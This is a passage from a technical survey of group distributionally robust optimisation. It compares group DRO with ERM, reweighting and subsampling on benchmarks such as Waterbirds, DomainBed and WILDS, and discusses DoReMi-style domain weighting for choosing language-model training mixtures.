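| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The three methods that use group labels showed statistically significant differences only on MultiNLI. Subsampling performed well with very little data, keeping 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 on CelebA. It was also about seven times faster per pass than group DRO.

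Careful tuning helped ERM the most. On Waterbirds, group DRO led ERM by 28 points in the study by Sagawa and colleagues, but leads by less than 2 here. On CelebA, the lead shrank from 41 points to 7. Much of the gain once credited to the worst-case objective on these two datasets therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline. On MultiNLI, the lead fell only from 11 points to 10.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that MultiNLI differs because its misleading pattern is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model must learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the link between negation and contradiction, but it discards or rarely samples most of the data. Group DRO can change the weights by less. They did not test this explanation, for example by varying the share of pairs with negations.

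Subsampling also depended less on regularisation. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting.

Early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling. The best reweighted run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If each pass draws as many images as the training set contains, the model had by then trained on each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but on only about 64% of the images of landbirds on land.

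### Why weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some models the weights have no effect on the final predictor. The results cover any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted training loss, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. This class includes ERM, inverse-size weighting and group DRO.

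Suppose the running example has d = 0 and one training example from each domain. The model has three inputs: one that equals 1 only in A, one that equals 1 only in B, and one that always equals 1. With coefficients a, b and c, it predicts a + c in A and b + c in B. It fits both examples whenever a + c = 0 and b + c = 1, so c can take any value.

A gradient step on A's example changes a and c by the same amount, and a step on B's example does the same to b and c. If all three coefficients start at zero, c therefore always equals a + b, whatever the weights. The only perfect fit that satisfies this condition is a = −1/3, b = 2/3 and c = 1/3. The weights affect how quickly training reaches this fit, but not the fit itself. ERM and group DRO therefore both predict 1/3 in a new domain where the first two inputs are zero.

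Removing an example does change the result. Without A's example, a stays at zero and b = c = 1/2, so the prediction in the new domain is 1/2. Subsampling can therefore work without regularisation even when reweighting cannot.

Zhai and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with more parameters than examples, trained with squared error, provided that the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss approaches zero. They check it on six images of handwritten digits, where ERM, inverse-size weighting and group DRO all converge to the same coefficients. For neural networks, they show that the predictions of a reweighted model and an ERM model become arbitrarily close as the width grows.

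Adding a weak ℓ2 penalty makes little difference to this result. If the penalised model's training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε, again for very wide networks. The penalty must be strong enough to worsen the training fit before the group weights matter, which agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

The results for classification are weaker. With logistic loss, a linear model's coefficients grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Positive weights do not change this classifier. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues need a penalty, and they prove agreement only on test points far enough from the boundary. The required distance is proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε), where ε is the training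 loss. Reducing the loss from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shortens this distance by only about 30%, so the theorem allows the two methods to disagree on many borderline examples.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may behave differently from practical ones, and that their theory assumes very long training. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds under standard training is therefore compatible with their theorems. They conclude that progress requires leaving this class of methods or designing new losses for it, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, since regularised group DRO and reweighting both improve on ERM in several of the experiments above.

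There is also a theoretical reason why discarding data might help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) studies max-margin linear classifiers on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are fairly common. The boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group tends to contain more of them than a small one. The paper proves that, under its conditions, cutting every group to the same size lowers the worst-group error.

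### Recent comparisons of pretrained models

*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) gives the broadest recent comparison, reporting worst-group accuracy on eight datasets, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 77.7 |
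| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 72.3 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| NICO++ | 37.6 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 40.0 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| Living17 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| Mean | 57.6 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 67.8 |

Group DRO improves on ERM by about 10 points on average, with most of the gain coming from CelebA and the chest X-rays of CheXpert. On NICO++ and Living17 it is within a point of ERM. It has no clear advantage over reweighting or resampling. Its mean is 1.3 points below that of reweighting, but the gap varies widely by dataset, with Group DRO 8 points behind on Waterbirds and 7 points ahead on MultiNLI.

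Jeong and colleagues also repeated the strong-penalty experiment and replicated the original result. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 23.5% on Waterbirds and 39.2% on CelebA, compared with 84.1% and 85.7% for group DRO. Their method gives each group a separate output layer. It minimises the largest loss over all pairings of layers and groups, together with each layer's loss on its own group. It averaged 69.5% on the eight datasets, less than a point above reweighting.

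*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark that creates groups by changing the visual style of images, also found reweighting and subsampling competitive with group DRO. As the training data became more diverse, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose to about the same level as the other methods'. The ranking may differ with small training sets. In experiments with about 800 training examples, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually did better than retraining only the last layer, but group DRO gained less than two methods that correct a model using explanations of its decisions.

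Better pretraining narrows the gap between groups more on some tasks than on others, and an ERM classifier built on a strong pretrained model can still fail badly on a rare group. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results for linear ERM classifiers on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 7.9% with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 65.9% with the larger ViT-L/14. On CelebA, it rose only from 11.9% to 28.3%, although average accuracy was 94.7% with both.

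*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when they were suitably pretrained and the classes were balanced. But worst-group accuracy collapsed during fine-tuning with standard settings when classes were balanced by upsampling or upweighting the loss, two common methods, and discarding data lowered it on some datasets. According to an explanation cited in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, such failures may occur because the effect of balancing depends on how well the pretrained features already separate the groups.

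For pretrained models with known groups, the evidence favours using the group labels, but it does not generally favour group DRO over balancing. The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO did better in all three studies that report it. For a new dataset, it makes sense to try subsampling or reweighting first, since both are simple, and then check whether group DRO improves on them.

### Wrong or missing group labels

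Group DRO can tolerate fairly poorly specified groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and smiling. Crossing these with hair colour gives 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those original groups and 37.8% for ERM.

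Rough group labels may still help because a hard group can keep a high error rate even when many of its images are mislabelled. Suppose a model misclassifies 60% of the waterbirds on land and 5% of those on water, and that 10% of the background labels are wrong. The group labelled "waterbirds on land" then contains about 50 correctly labelled images and 106 images of waterbirds on water, and its error rate is 23%. This is still far above the 5% in the other waterbird group, so group DRO raises its weight, but two thirds of the extra weight goes to the mislabelled images, most of which the model already classifies correctly.

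When only a few examples have group labels, one can train a second model to predict the rest. Shen and colleagues describe PG-DRO, a method that uses the predicted probabilities directly. An example with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of an example in that group's average loss. In their own version, the group predictor is trained on its effect on the worst validation loss, so it doesn't have to predict the groups accurately.

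Training without group labels lowers worst-group accuracy less than one might expect, provided that the validation data have them. In experiments by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, balancing only the classes gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, about 4 points below group DRO. Choosing models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM.

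Those validation labels must also cover enough rare examples. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type in the Waterbirds validation set equally between land and water backgrounds, and they warn that a skewed set would make tuning noisier. A validation set of about 1,200 images in the training proportions would include only 14 waterbirds on land, so one error would change the measured worst-group accuracy by 7 points.

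## Tests on domains absent from training

Low risk on the worst training domain guarantees low risk on a new domain only if the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. Group DRO might still help with other new domains, for instance by discouraging the model from relying on a feature that fails in one of the training domains. Researchers test this by holding out whole domains during training and measuring accuracy on them afterwards.

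### DomainBed

By 2020, dozens of methods for domain generalisation had appeared, each tested with its own networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a testbed that runs fourteen methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Two of these, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain altered handwritten digits. The others contain real images, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of PACS.

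The procedure hides each domain in turn, trains on the rest, measures accuracy on the hidden one and averages the results. For each method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They set aside 20% of each domain's images for choosing among the 20 models. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 models in all. Except on the digits, every model started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

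The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over the three repetitions. V-REx is the variance form of risk extrapolation.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.0 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
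| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 66.4 ± 0.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 33.6 ± 2.9 |
| Mean | 66.6 | 64.8 | 65.6 |

No other method beat ERM's mean by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any change of method did.

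Group DRO's mean is 1.8 points below ERM's, and V-REx's is 1.0 below. If the errors are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.4 and 0.5 points, though three repetitions give only a rough estimate of them. DomainNet accounts for about three fifths of group DRO's deficit and all of V-REx's. The DomainNet scores were similar in the first version of the study, at 41.2% for ERM and 33.7% for group DRO.

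A hard training domain may have dominated the objective on DomainNet, as in the running example when d is large. But invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which does not respond to the level of risk, scored only 33.9% there, so the cause may be something else.

### Choosing the settings

Someone who trains for an unseen domain has no data from it for tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings, and they compare three rules:

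1. Training-domain validation pools the held-back images from all the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. The table above uses this rule.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each candidate several times, omitting a different training domain each time, and measures accuracy on the omitted domain. It then retrains the settings with the best average on all the training domains.
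3. Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on images from the hidden domain. This is an oracle, which nobody could use in practice.

The next table gives the mean accuracy under each rule, for all seven datasets and then without DomainNet.

| Rule | ERM, all | Group DRO, all | V-REx, all | ERM, six | Group DRO, six | V-REx, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 66.6 | 64.8 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
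| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 74.6 |

With all seven datasets included, ERM ranks first of the three methods under every rule, while the order of group DRO and V-REx depends on the rule. Without DomainNet, ERM never ranks first. Dropping a dataset after seeing the scores is not a sound way to choose the best method, and most of these margins are within the noise, but the change in ranking shows how little the methods differ in score.

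The validation rule can also reverse the order of methods on a single dataset. On Terra Incognita, group DRO trails ERM by 2.9 points under training-domain validation but leads by 3.5 under leave-one-domain-out validation. On Colored MNIST, V-REx scores 51.8% under training-domain validation and 67.0% with the oracle, where ERM scores 57.8%. When the hidden domain is the one with reversed colours, colour still predicts the label well on the validation images, so training-domain validation favours settings that make V-REx's penalty weak.

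Leave-one-domain-out validation cannot solve this problem on Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves a single training domain. The largest risk then equals the average risk, and the variance between risks is zero, so ERM, group DRO and V-REx have the same objective. Validation therefore cannot show how strong the penalty should be with two training domains.

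Training-domain validation also suits ERM better than group DRO. Accuracy on pooled images is an average over one fixed mixture, so this rule selects the group DRO model that does best on ERM's criterion. Selecting by the lowest accuracy among the omitted domains would better fit a method meant to protect the worst domain, though this estimate would be noisier. Good validation accuracy is also weak evidence of good accuracy in a new domain. In the causal example of Jalaldoust and colleagues, the classifier with the lowest errors in the source domains was wrong about half the time in a new one.

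Even the oracle's scores are hard to interpret. They may be too high, because the rule uses test data, or too low, because DomainBed applies the rule only to the final version of each model, which rules out early stopping.

### WILDS

DomainBed tests whether a network trained on photographs and paintings can recognise cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created the benchmark, question how realistic this is, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. The tasks in WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, are closer to real uses. For some tasks, WILDS also supplies separate validation domains, so users can tune on one new hospital and test on another.

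Jeong and colleagues report results on two WILDS tasks with unseen domains, taking the baseline scores from a 2023 study by Hyungu Kahng and others. The model must detect tumour tissue at a new hospital in Camelyon17 and identify animals photographed by new cameras in iWildCam. iWildCam is scored by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications into a score for each species, then averages those scores so that rare species count as much as common ones. The uncertainties are standard deviations across ten runs for Camelyon17 and three for iWildCam.

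| Task | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 71.5 ± 8.3 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 (%) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | not reported |

On Camelyon17, the three methods are indistinguishable, because each difference is smaller than its standard error. On iWildCam, group DRO scores about five standard errors below ERM. ERM's Camelyon17 score comes from a network trained from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 84.2%, a far larger gain than either robust objective gives.

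On the Camelyon17 validation set, which comes from a different unseen hospital, the methods ranked in the opposite order. Group DRO scored 85.5%, ERM 84.9% and V-REx 82.3%. Some of this reversal is chance, but it also illustrates how unreliably performance at one new hospital predicts performance at another.

In PovertyMap, models predict wealth from satellite images of countries absent from training, with an added subpopulation shift between urban and rural areas. Group DRO did no better than ERM even on a worst-group measure, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in whichever of urban or rural areas had the lower value. This correlation was 0.45 for ERM and 0.39 for group DRO, each with a standard deviation of 0.06 over five runs.

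The results differ for pure subpopulation shift, where the mixture guarantee applies. In the same study, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a comment-toxicity task also from WILDS, was about 7 points higher than ERM's.

Jeong and colleagues' method, which uses a separate output layer for each training domain, reached 87.8% on Camelyon17, ahead of pretrained ERM. On iWildCam, its macro F1 was 31.5%, level with ERM.

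### A 2026 re-evaluation on text

DomainBed and WILDS date from 2020, and most of the networks in these comparisons are small by current standards. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, apply DomainBed's training protocol to text classification, with nineteen methods including group DRO. They study what happens when the link between a text's source and its label changes. For example, a clinic might first contribute notes from patients selected as likely to have a drug problem, and later send notes from all its patients. A model that had learned to associate the clinic's abbreviations with drug abuse would then predict it too often.

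The toolkit measures the link as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' label rates. If 40% of one clinic's notes and 10% of another's mention drug abuse, the value is log 4, about 1.4. Resampling the test notes to swap the rates changes it to −1.4. Tan and colleagues report that ERM and oracle model selection both fail under such shifts. Balancing the training data to remove the link remained a strong baseline.

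Although the benchmark derives from work on domain generalisation, all its test sources appear in training. Each test set is a mixture of source-label combinations, so, as on Colored MNIST, the mixture guarantee applies only if the groups are those combinations. The study adds to the evidence on balancing but provides little evidence about new clinics.

### Label noise as an explanation

ERM does well on unseen domains, which is surprising if it relies on misleading features. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) looked for conditions under which other methods should beat ERM, and settled on label noise.

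The theory concerns linear classifiers with more inputs than training examples. One set of inputs determines the true label in every domain. Another, the spurious set, agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of the training examples. The remaining inputs are irrelevant, but there are enough of them for the classifier to memorise any example. Each recorded label is wrong with probability η.

A classifier that uses the reliable inputs must memorise only the examples with wrong labels, a fraction η. One that uses the spurious inputs must memorise every example where they disagree with the recorded label, a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη. The difference between the two is

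(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

which shrinks as the noise grows. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.9, the reliable classifier memorises none and the spurious one 100 if there is no noise. At η = 0.25 the numbers are 250 and 300, and at η = 0.4 they are 400 and 420.

Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the shortest coefficient vector, and each memorised example adds to the length. Qiao and Low assume that the spurious pattern needs smaller coefficients than the reliable one. Without noise, the extra memorising that the spurious classifier requires can outweigh this advantage. With enough noise, the advantage is larger than the effect of the extra memorising, and ERM ends up with the spurious classifier. In simulations, noise raised error in the minority group much more than in the majority group, while more training data lowered both.

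Qiao and Low argue that IRM, V-REx and group DRO resist noisy labels during training, and they found benefits in some synthetic tests with strong spurious patterns. But on real datasets with added label noise, they found no clear evidence that this resistance makes the methods perform better than ERM. Their experiments covered both subpopulation shifts and new domains. They conjecture that spurious patterns harm ERM less in practice than in theory.

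These results do not show whether a noisy domain dominates the group DRO objective, because the theory assumes the same noise in every group. For two classes, flipping labels with probability η changes a group's error rate from r to η + (1 − 2η)r. The differences between groups shrink, but the worst group stays the worst, so with unlimited data group DRO still selects the same predictor. Testing whether a noisy domain dominates would require adding noise to only some domains.

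### Random forests and held-out counties

Most of the evidence so far is on the average accuracy of neural networks. Freni and colleagues instead apply the worst-case objective to random forests and measure the largest error among several unseen domains.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts a constant in each, normally the average outcome of the training examples there. The simplest version of the new method grows the trees as usual, then recalculates each tree's constants to minimise that tree's largest domain risk. A tree with one leaf reproduces the running example. With d = 0 and 90% of the data from A, the usual constant is 0.1 and the new one is 0.5. With many leaves, the method must choose the constants jointly, because a domain's risk depends on all of them, but the problem remains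 convex.

The user can minimise the largest mean squared error, regret or negative reward. The negative reward is the error minus the error of always predicting zero.

The first simulation has three domains and 1,000 training observations. The outcome is a bent line plus noise, with one slope for negative inputs and another for positive ones. The slopes are −0.5 and 4 in the first domain, 3 and 0.5 in the second, and 2.5 and 1 in the third. Freni and colleagues averaged the errors over 20 repetitions.

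| Method | Largest domain error | Pooled error | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forest | 24.9 | 12.8 | 0.08 |
| Recalculated constants | 16.8 | 13.7 | 1.03 |
| Worst-case splits and constants | 16.5 | 13.8 | 38.6 |
| Best possible for the largest error | 16.6 | 13.9 | – |

Recalculating the constants for the worst case lowers the largest error by a third and raises the pooled error by 6%. Growing the trees for the worst case as well takes far longer and improves the result little. The line with the lowest worst-case error has slopes of 1.25 and 2.25, halfway between those of the first two domains. The third domain's error on this line is about 8.6, too low to affect the solution.

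Further simulations used between two and eight domains with five inputs. The new forest's largest error was lower than a standard forest's, and a group DRO neural network's was the highest of all the methods. The network also did worst when all the domains were identical. The worst-case objective and ERM then agree apart from sampling error, so the network's poor result probably reflects how well it fits this kind of data rather than the objective. The new forest matched the standard one when the domains were identical, which suggests that protecting against the worst case reduces accuracy little when the protection is unnecessary. Results for the negative reward and the regret were qualitatively similar when the same risk was used for training and evaluation.

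All these simulations test on new observations from the training domains, whereas the real-data experiment tests on counties absent from training. It uses 1990 US census data on 20,640 small areas in California, with median house value as the outcome and counties as domains. Freni and colleagues divided the 25 largest counties into five folds of neighbouring counties, trained on four folds and recorded the largest mean squared error among the five counties in the remaining fold.

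| Held-out fold | Standard forest | Worst-case forest | Group DRO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The worst-case forest beat the standard one in four folds, significantly in three. The gains ranged from 3% to 23%, but in the second fold the worst-case forest's error was 24% higher. Its largest error, averaged over the folds, was about 5% lower.

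The worst-case forest also had the lower maximum error in 126 of 200 random choices of five test counties. Freni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001, but their binomial test treats the 200 comparisons as independent. If the test sets come from the same 25 counties, any two share one county on average, and their training sets overlap even more. The evidence therefore still favours the worst-case forest, but less strongly than the p-value suggests.

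Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo were consistently harder to predict from other counties, while errors within each county were comparatively stable. This suggests that their high errors came mainly from differences between counties rather than a high noise floor. Raw squared error is a more reasonable objective here than when one domain is noisier.

### Measuring a worst case with few domains

Group DRO is designed to reduce worst-case risk, but DomainBed ranks methods by their average accuracy over hidden domains. On PACS, ERM's accuracy was 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, averaging 85.5%. A method with 81% accuracy on all four would have a better worst case, but DomainBed would rank it below ERM because its average would be 4.5 points lower.

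Replacing the average with the minimum would not fully solve the problem, because each of the four scores comes from a different model, trained on a different set of three domains. The minimum is therefore not the worst-case accuracy of any one model. If several domains are held out at once, as in the California experiment, a single model can be tested on all of them, but fewer domains remain for training.

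Having few test domains also limits the conclusions. Suppose domains are independent draws from a large population and a fixed model does especially badly on a tenth of them. The chance that four test domains include none of that tenth is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A benchmark needs 29 test domains to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Retraining with new random seeds does not help, because the test hospitals or image styles stay the same. Neighbouring counties are also less informative than independent ones, since they probably share a housing market.

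Camera traps could support a better test because they provide many sites, but macro F1 over all test images does not show how the model performed at the worst camera. A test of group DRO on such data would use a worst-case rule on separate validation sites to choose settings, then report the error at each unseen site and the spread of results across different selections of sites and across training runs.

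## Choosing data mixtures for language models

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and must decide how much of each to use. They often don't know what people will use the model for, so it seems natural to focus on the source where the model does worst. However, raw worst-case loss is a particularly poor guide to choosing the mixture, because some kinds of text are much harder to predict than others.

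### Why difficult text attracts weight

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A standard licence notice is easy to predict after the first few words. News stories contain names and events that no model could predict, so their noise floor (the lowest loss any model could reach) is higher.

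Suppose a model's average loss per word is 3.8 on restaurant reviews and 4.1 on news, and the lowest achievable losses are 3.2 and 4.0. Group DRO would shift weight from reviews, where the loss could fall by up to 0.6, to news, where it could fall by at most 0.1.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that ordinary training neglects reviews for a different reason. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, on Yelp restaurant reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32. When reviews made up 10% of the training data and newswire sentences the rest, perplexity rose to 43. Both models had 500,000 reviews to train on, but the number of training steps was also fixed, so the second model spent only about a tenth of its training on reviews.

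### A worst case over topics

Oren and colleagues automatically sorted the training sentences into ten topics and minimised the worst loss over mixtures of topics, with a cap on how far each topic's share could grow. They used the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, as a proxy for each topic's entropy and subtracted it from the topic's loss.

A bigram model predicts text badly, so its loss is too high a baseline for every topic. This matters only if the baseline is further off for some topics than for others. If longer context could lower the loss by 1.5 in news and by 1.0 in reviews, the baseline would overstate the lowest achievable loss by 0.5 more in news, and news would get too little weight.

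When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the method's perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than standard training's, a recovery of about half of the 11 points lost. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were absent from training, it was 4 points lower. Hotel reviews resemble the restaurant reviews that standard training had neglected, although they are not a mixture of restaurant reviews and news.

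Oren and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on news and became less robust as the share of reviews fell. Without the topics, the worst case ranged over arbitrary sets of sentences, and perplexity rose above 80 because the hardest sentences were often garbled. These results support subtracting a baseline, but the main tests were all on reviews, so they show how much reviews gain when weight moves away from news but provide less evidence of the harm to performance on news.

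### How DoReMi produces a mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, turned group DRO into a tool for choosing data proportions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on some initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, by group DRO. A domain's loss is the average over its tokens of the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, with negative differences set to zero. The exponential update raises the weight of domains where this excess loss is high.
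3. Average the domain weights over all the training steps and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model in the standard way on data sampled with the averaged weights.

The last step trains the large model to minimise average rather than worst-case loss on a fixed mixture, as in ERM, so the model has no separate guarantee for its worst domain.

Setting negative differences to zero, or clipping, can distort the weights. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half. The average difference is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25. A domain can therefore gain weight just because the two models make errors on different tokens. If such differences are larger in unpredictable text, clipping brings back some of the bias that the baseline was meant to remove.

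Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each and the final model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one. The share of general web text (Pile-CC) rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%.

The new mixture raised average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture. The model trained on it matched the baseline model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 and had lower perplexity in all 22 domains. These were large gains in 2023, but the default mixture was chosen by rule of thumb, and none of the five tasks tested mathematics or programming.

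On a second dataset, GLaM, which has eight domains, one round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched the accuracy of a mixture that other researchers had tuned on downstream tasks, although DoReMi used no information about those tasks.

### Where the gains come from

With exact training, DoReMi could return its initial mixture. Subtracting the risk of a fixed reference predictor can make the reference the solution, as in the running example. This happens in DoReMi if the reference model has the lowest possible average loss on its mixture, because no other model can then have a lower loss in every domain.

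The large changes on The Pile must therefore come from the limits of actual training. When Xie and colleagues trained another 280-million-parameter model on the new mixture, it had lower perplexity than the reference in all 22 domains. That would be impossible if the reference were the best model for its own mixture. The new weights seem to have helped the model learn more from the same number of tokens.

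The proxy also starts untrained but is compared with a fully trained reference model, so its early excess losses mostly measure how much it has left to learn. Xie and colleagues found that the weights changed most at the beginning of training. They suggest that the model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, while from text in between it learns patterns that also help with other text.

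The size of the proxy model affected the results considerably. The table gives the log perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model (lower is better).

| Source of the mixture | Average over domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70M proxy | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150M proxy | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280M proxy | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1B proxy | 1.54 | 1.58 |

The proxy with a billion parameters did worse than a standard model of the same size in every domain, although its domain weights still improved the large model. Xie and colleagues suspect that, at this size, weighting the losses works less well than sampling the data in the same proportions. The larger proxy also favoured a different collection of web text, OpenWebText, so the method does not identify a single correct mixture for the dataset.

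To test the baseline, they also ran the method on the proxy's raw loss, which gives more weight to the hardest domains, and on the negative of the reference model's loss, which gives more weight to the easiest. Neither matched the accuracy achieved with excess loss.

### Unstable weights and cheaper methods

Later researchers criticised DoReMi mainly for the computation it requires and its unstable weights. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) reports that DoReMi's domain weights fluctuate considerably during training, so the result may depend on how long the proxy model trains. CHAMELEON's method, which does not use a worst-case objective, trains one small model with equal domain weights and represents each domain by the average of the model's internal activations. During pre-training, it gives more weight to domains that resemble the others.

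For example, suppose two domains have identical representations and a third has nothing in common with them. If all the representations have length one and the method's one parameter has a moderate value, the first two domains each receive 42% of the weight and the third receives 16%. A rare and distinct domain therefore gets less than an equal share, whereas a worst-case method might protect it.

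On a dataset with seven domains, Xie, Tonin and Cevher's method needed 0.8 GPU hours to find the domain weights, compared with 7.4 for DoReMi and 56 to train the final model. They report lower perplexity than with DoReMi or equal weights. Their final model had only 684 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about large models.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong oscillations in DoReMi's weights. Language models usually see each training document only once, so the loss in a domain varies with the documents in the current batch. The paper's method learns a probability distribution over mixtures, which changes more smoothly than a single set of weights, and adjusts it to lower the loss on a validation set. The paper reports matching the average accuracy of RegMix, which fits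 a regression to many small training runs, with 0.8% of RegMix's training compute. Unlike DoReMi, however, the method requires someone to choose a validation set as its target.

Other researchers have tried to make the group DRO update more stable. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract an optional penalty for unequal group weights. Before updating the model, their algorithm extrapolates the weights along their latest change, which takes little memory because there are far fewer groups than parameters. They prove that, under conditions on the inputs, the algorithm learns a single artificial neuron whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. This guarantee is stronger than the usual ones for non-convex problems, which only cover reaching a stationary point.

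The constant factor matters when one group is noisy. If even the best neuron has a squared error of 4 in that group, the guarantee allows an error proportional to 4, no matter how much data the learner has. Cao and colleagues report that the extrapolated update "shows promise" in language-model pre-training, but their theorem does not cover language models.

Some recent methods also give a domain more weight for a high noise floor instead of subtracting it. *DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) fits a curve to each domain's loss during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected data. It then sets each domain's new share using a score proportional to the level where the curve flattens out. If the model learns two domains equally fast and has the same amount left to gain on each, the less predictable one receives more data. Zhang reports gains of about 2 to 4 percentage points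 on four benchmarks. But some of the fitted curves explain less than half of the variation in the loss, and the score also depends on learning speed and remaining improvement, so the gains can't be attributed to the noise term in particular.

### Mixtures for a stated target

A developer who can say what the model is for can choose the mixture that suits that purpose. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict the loss on a chosen target from the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the share h_i of each domain. The simpler of their two formulas is

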